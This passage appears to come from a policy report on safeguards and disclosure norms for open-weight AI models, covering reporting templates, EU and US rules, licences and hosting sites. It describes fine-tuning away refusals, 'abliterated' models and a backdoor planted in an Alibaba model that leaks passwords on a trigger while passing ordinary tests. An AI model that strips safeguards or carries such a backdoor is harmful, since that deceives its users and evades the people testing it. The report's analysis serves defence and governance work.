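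Tests of the weights could detect strong filtering without the developer's cooperation. A laboratory would fine-tune away the model's refusals, then compare its knowledge of dangerous biology with its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A model that had only learned to refuse would now answer well. If the tested model knew much less about the dangerous subject, the laboratory could fine-tune it on unrelated text to see whether the knowledge returned. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, this soon restored knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but it did not supply knowledge that the model had never learned.

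Such a test would probably miss light filtering of the kind OpenAI used for gpt-oss, and it can't distinguish a filtered dataset from one that never contained much virology. It would also need calibrating before anyone used it to judge a company. A laboratory could do this by checking whether the test separates the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues have published from their unfiltered ones.

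Developers' responses to a reporting norm would help show which explanation is right. If many developers began reporting a safeguard within weeks, for models they had already released, they had been using it all along. If they reported it only for their next generation of models, the norm had probably changed what they do. If they reported that they had tried the available methods and found them useless, the methods would be the problem. DeepSeek's peer review was a small experiment of this kind, but it produced no information on the five categories, and the reviewers may never have asked about them.

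## Reporting templates, commitments and laws

A developer is more likely to report a safeguard if someone asks about it. A reporting template is a standard list of things to cover at release. Several exist, but some suit open-weight models much better than others. Laws and voluntary commitments determine whether a developer has to fill one in, and most open-weight developers are currently not required to.

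### Guides to what a developer should do

UK AISI wrote an example checklist of questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open-weight release. The August 2025 post that introduces it sorts risk-management measures into three groups. Model-based measures, such as data curation, change the weights. Scaffolding-based measures, such as content filters, come with the model, but users can remove them. Procedural measures are decisions about the release, including who audits the model, who gets it first and whether to publish the weights at all.

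This grouping would be useful in a report because readers could quickly see whether all of a developer's measures fall under scaffolding. UK AISI also rates the measures but describes the ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, produced guidance with GitHub in 2024. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that this guidance divides responsibility among model providers, companies that adapt models, hosting services and application developers. This division makes sense for open weights because several parties may have handled a model before anyone misuses it, and the original developer can report only on its own part.

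The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. According to CDT (2024), a digital rights group, the first draft covers only deliberate misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, deception, and sexual imagery of children or non-consenting adults. CDT objected that people can also deliberately use a model to discriminate or spread convincing falsehoods. But a narrow scope suits a reporting norm, which should start with only a few questions.

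The AI Alliance, an industry group, wanted the draft to explain more clearly how its seven objectives apply to open models. That seems reasonable, because any objective that depends on monitoring how customers use a model needs a different version for developers who can't do that.

### Chae and colleagues' safety card

Chae and colleagues have designed a form called a safety card for open-weight developers to fill in. Its three main parts cover the model's origin, the source of its safety training and its tested behaviour.

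Under origin, the developer names the model it started from and any other model that influenced the result, such as one that wrote training examples or judged which answers were better. The developer also estimates how much of the training data came from such sources. A model trained on another's answers can pick up its refusals and blind spots. A start-up that trained on a closed model's output may therefore have a fairly cautious model without having done any safety work, and the card would reveal this.

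The part on safety training lists seven stages, including fine-tuning on example conversations and learning from human preferences. For most stages, the developer states the source of the feedback, such as people or another AI model.

For tested behaviour, the developer gives much more information than a general disclaimer would, describing how the model responds to direct harmful requests, paraphrased ones, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks. The sample answer gives a 95% refusal rate for direct requests. The developer also states the size of the test set, the date and whether a person or a language model graded the answers.

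The card is weaker on what matters most for open weights. It has a short section on bypassing safeguards, where the developer can report whether fine-tuning removed them and how much effort this took, but it has no entry for what the model could do afterwards. A developer could accurately report that refusals disappeared after an hour of fine-tuning without telling readers whether the resulting model can help make a pathogen. The card also has an entry for the most effective bypass method, which a public report should probably describe only vaguely.

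The template's subject-specific sections cover medicine, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety. None covers biological or chemical weapons, and the only mention of hacking is a line on requests for malicious code. For data curation, the section on synthetic data has a box for content filtering, with the options yes, no and partial. The answer would be "yes" for both IBM's filter for offensive language and the *Deep Ignorance* filter for dangerous biology, so it doesn't show what kind of content was removed.

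The card has nine sections, which is in tension with Chae and colleagues' own advice not to overload developers with disclosure items. Only the section on numerical safety tests is optional, because they consider it more important to know where a model came from than how it scores. A better card for managing misuse of open weights would require test results after tampering and make many of the boxes optional.

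### A framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI

Z.ai, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote the newest guide with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework (Tse and colleagues, November 2026) applies only to models at or near the frontier and sorts them into three zones.

Developers can release a green-zone model with open weights, along with documentation and whatever monitoring is possible. A model qualifies for the green zone only if its risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals or fine-tuned it for harm. Developers restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model.

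Developers choose a zone by weighing where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, and how well society could absorb the harm. Because society's ability to absorb harm can change, a model that is too dangerous to release one year can be acceptable the next. For example, if a model can exploit a flaw in a common type of hospital network, the risk of releasing it falls once hospitals have fixed the flaw.

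Tse and colleagues give no scores or weights for the four considerations and recommend judging them together. Two honest companies could therefore put the same model in different zones. Requiring each company to publish its reasons would help, but the framework gives little detail on what the documentation should contain. Its most specific items are for models that reason at length before answering. Developers of these models should disclose whether they monitor the reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

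The framework is stricter on testing than most developers are in practice. It treats testing a maliciously fine-tuned version as necessary before an open release, and it recommends new tests whenever the training data, the methods or the model's tools change materially. It uses Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as its example of staged access, but it does not mention a tampering evaluation of that model and contains no promise by Z.ai to follow the recommendations. Still, Z.ai told surveyors earlier in 2026 that it had published no safety framework, and it has now put its name to a fairly demanding one that outsiders can compare its next release with.

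The table compares the guides by safeguard. The entries for UK AISI and the Partnership on AI draw on a comparison by Casper and colleagues, who found that both cover all five categories. NIST's draft is not in the table because its seven objectives don't match the categories.

| Safeguard | UK AISI | Partnership on AI and GitHub | Chae and colleagues | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Covered, as a top priority | Covered | One box for content filtering | Covered, as the leading defence |
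| Tamper-resistant training | Covered | Covered | No entry | Covered, as promising but unreliable |
| Tampering evaluations | Covered, as crucial | Covered | Effort needed to remove safeguards, but not later abilities | Covered, as necessary before release |
| Staged deployment | Covered | Covered | No entry | Covered, mainly for the yellow zone |
| Model provenance | Covered | Covered | Detailed, but relies on the developer's word | Covered |

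The safety card is the most detailed of the four forms, but it covers the five categories least well. The broad guides are mostly about what a developer should do, and the developer decides how much to write about it.

### What a short entry could look like

A form covering all five categories can be short. The example entry below uses an invented model, Fernhill-30B, and invented figures.

| Item | Invented entry for Fernhill-30B |
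|---|---|
| Size and training | 30 billion weights, 6 trillion tokens, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Training data curation | Removed 2.8% of pretraining documents with a filter for biological threats, using 0.7% of the training compute. No filter for hacking. An earlier filter had no measurable effect on a small test model. |
| Tamper-resistant training | None. One published method failed after 200 fine-tuning steps in a trial. |
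| Tampering evaluation | After 2,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning (32,000 examples), the score on a virology test rose from 27% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. No test of hacking ability. |
| Staged deployment | Gave the weights to eight outside testers three weeks before release. |
| Model provenance | Signed files. No watermark. |
| Outside testing | Permission to test the safeguards in good faith, with a promise not to sue. |

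This entry includes two failures and two admissions that the developer did nothing about hacking. Another developer could learn which method not to try, and a security company would know what to test first. An attacker would learn very little, because the entry doesn't identify the removed documents or the fine-tuning data.

Outsiders could repeat the virology test, but they would need to choose their own harmful data, and they could not verify the 2.8% figure. A fuller version would explain what the virology test measures, but even this one is more informative about misuse than most of the model cards in Casper and colleagues' audit.

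### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on the models. Article 53(2) exempts developers from this duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card is often enough to meet the information requirement. A card with no information on misuse can therefore help a developer qualify for the exemption.

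Open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. For example, the Swiss project described in the report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has published a training summary using the European Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright. It has also made all its training data public, so outsiders can inspect it directly.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm. The EU presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

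operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

For the invented Fernhill-30B, the formula gives 6 × 30 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, roughly a ninth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. Many newer open models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Only that fraction counts in the formula, so a very large model can still fall below the threshold.

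Developers of models with systemic risk can show they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must decide before going ahead whether a model's risks are acceptable, using defined risk tiers with a safety margin. They must also build in safeguards such as filtering, refusal training and phased access, and submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release.

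The requirement for a report before release fits the argument for reporting norms well, because the report arrives while someone could still object to the release. But the report goes to regulators, so other developers can't learn from it unless the company also publishes it.

Other parts of the code fit open weights less well. It includes continuous monitoring, which isn't possible for private copies of a model. It also requires strong protection against theft, but for an open-weight model this requirement ends when the weights are released. Özcan and colleagues write that the code recognises the monitoring problem and encourages open developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

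The EU rules can also apply to people who modify models. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk legally becomes its provider. This could in principle include someone who strips the safeguards from a powerful model and shares the result, but many such people use pseudonyms, so regulators would first have to identify them.

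### Who signed the European code

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list includes several developers of open models: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on it.

Five of the fourteen developers in Casper and colleagues' audit have signed the code. The documentation for all five of their models mentioned safety-related data curation, compared with three of the other eleven. This does not show that the code improved reporting, because the documents for Phi-4 and Granite date from 2024, before the code existed. Companies that already reported more were probably more willing to sign.

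Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice because it considered the code too restrictive, and said that Europe was on the wrong path. TechInformed notes that companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their obligations. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, but these benefits have clearly not been enough to attract the leading Chinese developers.

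Meta did sign a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, along with Mistral and Black Forest Labs, according to the European Commission. The EU's marking requirements took effect in August 2026, but for open models they have the same weakness as China's labelling standard.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Chae and colleagues, a developer counts as large only if it has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million.

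Both conditions favour open-weight developers, though the law is not aimed at them. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion weights, all active for every token, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Chae and colleagues write that only a few models, all closed, are known or projected to exceed this threshold. A start-up could also train a very large model, publish the weights and remain exempt because its revenue is too low.

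SB 53 is closer to a public reporting norm than the European code is in one respect, because the company has to publish its account. But that account describes the company's general approach to risk, so it doesn't have to include what another developer would want to know about a particular model's filter.

Other states have taken up their own measures, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. An open-weight developer needs to know whether its models and revenue are large enough for each measure to apply, and whether publishing the weights changes its duties.

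### Promises and guidance

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and what it would do if it could not keep them below a set level. The signatories included Meta, Mistral, IBM and Z.ai, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Open-weight developers have a mixed record of keeping the promise. Meta published a framework and later updated it. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. Z.ai said in 2026 that it had not published a framework. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai seems to have faced significant consequences as a result.

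China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance that directly addresses open models. According to Tse and colleagues, the guidance is that developers and open-source communities should write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of a downloaded model, and specify forbidden uses. This could start a reporting norm for the companies that have not joined the European code, though the guidance mainly covers informing users rather than other developers.

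In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that the models also help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. CBS News' account of the letter mentions no promise to report on safeguards. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

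Two of the signatories, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published more practical joint guidance in October 2026 for organisations that run open models. The guidance, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, sorts 30 types of risk into five categories. The companies warn that users may have to supply controls that the provider of a closed model would handle.

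Its advice on provenance is the most relevant to reporting. It says organisations should check the developer's cryptographic signature on the file before testing how the model behaves, and record the model's integrity as an open risk if there is no signature. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model, which then disclosed a project's passwords and keys in response to a trigger. An organisation could run hundreds of ordinary tests on such a model without ever activating the backdoor.

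This guidance puts much of the work on the user, who depends on information from the developer. A hospital, for example, can check a file's signature only if the developer signed it, and can look up whether the training data was filtered only if the developer documented that. Microsoft and NVIDIA could do a lot to help the companies they advise by reporting more about their own open models.

### The White House review

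In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models before release. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that the order called for companies to submit models 30 days ahead. On 4 August, the White House told American companies that the review would exclude open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds "at least for now". All three accounts rely on unnamed sources or other media, and the review framework may never become public.

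The government can still test open models despite the exclusion. CAISI had examined Kimi K3 with UK AISI only weeks earlier. But the exclusion removes an occasion when an open-weight developer would have had to assemble its evidence before release.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this exclusion is a mistake. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, which is closed, reached an external company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less. If the exclusion lasts, a company could avoid a review by publishing a model's weights, which it can't undo.

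Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a safeguard review should test the model after tampering. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that such reviews are pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, although closed providers can at least catch some of those who do.

### Licences and use policies

Developers also try to bind users through licences and acceptable use policies. The two can conflict, as they do for Alibaba's Qwen. Chae and colleagues trace the conflict to the wording of Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models. The licence grants broad rights, sets out all the conditions for passing the work on, and does not require users to accept anything first. They conclude that it is incompatible with a separate list of forbidden uses.

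The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not allow a licence to restrict the fields in which software can be used. A licence that forbids weapons research is therefore not open source by that definition, even if few people would object to the restriction.

It may also be unclear whether users have consented to a use policy. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew or should have known about them. *Apertus 1.5* combines an Apache 2.0 licence, a use policy and gated distribution. A gate helps establish consent if users must accept the policy before downloading, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the policy and the licence. It also doesn't apply to copies shared elsewhere.

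Model weights may not be protected by copyright, because copyright requires a human author. No court has settled this. If weights are not protected, a developer could still enforce a contract against someone who agreed to it, but would have little legal recourse against someone who got the file from another person.

Some developers write the restrictions into their own licences. Meta can terminate the Llama 4 licence if a user breaks its policy, but the user still has the model. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although their licence explicitly forbade it.

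Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that includes the use policy and replaces the copyright notice with the model card. Apache users must keep the notices when they pass a work on, so under the revised licence a developer's safety information, which often gets lost at present, would presumably stay with copies of the model.

In Europe, the proposal could give developers that add use restrictions to their licences more documentation duties than those that add none. If regulators define "free and open-source" as the Open Source Initiative does, a licence with use restrictions would not qualify for the Article 53(2) exemption. People who want better documentation may welcome this, but it would give developers a reason to keep using Apache 2.0 without added restrictions.

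In 2024, the NTIA, which advises the US president on telecommunications, described an option for the US government to review and approve licences before developers release model weights. Approving the wording of licences would probably achieve little, because they are hard to enforce.

### What hosting sites can enforce

Laws and licences are much easier to enforce against the original developer than against the people who copy and modify its model. Hosting sites are therefore an attractive place for enforcement, since most people get open models from a few of them. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites could make users acknowledge safety information before downloading, display well-documented models more prominently, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

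Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has removed. The site evidently doesn't make refusals a condition of hosting. Tse and colleagues also note that the restrictions on an original model are often lost when someone uploads a modified version.

MacCarthy would go further and ban dangerous open models that fail a government assessment. He argues that such a ban could work because people need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company like Amazon to run them. His claim about getting the weights is doubtful. The NTIA points out that people who have downloaded a model can share it by other means, and that Mistral published one of its own models through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to each other.

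The second part is stronger for the largest models, which need so much hardware that a criminal who couldn't rent it from a major cloud company would struggle to run them. But the image and video models that offenders use to make abusive material can often run on a single home computer, so controls on cloud companies would not affect them.

MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and he proposes cooperation with China. He also suggests making safety compliance a condition of access to the American market. That would give Chinese developers a reason to comply if they earn enough from American customers, but those that give their weights away may earn very little.

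Most of the image models linked to abuse imagery were probably trained with far less than 10²⁵ operations, so the compute thresholds also leave the best-documented kind of misuse outside the rules for systemic risk. Lowering the thresholds enough to include these models would bring in many university projects too. A threshold based on what a model can generate would suit these models better than one based on computing power.

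Hosting sites could close part of this gap without a new law. Hugging Face already has a standard format for model cards, but the sections on risks and limitations are optional. It could require anyone uploading a new base model to give a short answer on each of the five categories, even if the answer is only "we did not do this". The requirement would apply to Chinese and Californian companies alike, whatever the size of the model.

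Some developers would lie or write something meaningless, and Hugging Face could not check most of the answers. Others might move to a rival such as China's ModelScope. But a developer that left would lose many of its users, so a few compulsory questions on Hugging Face might well get more answers from open-weight developers than the current laws do.
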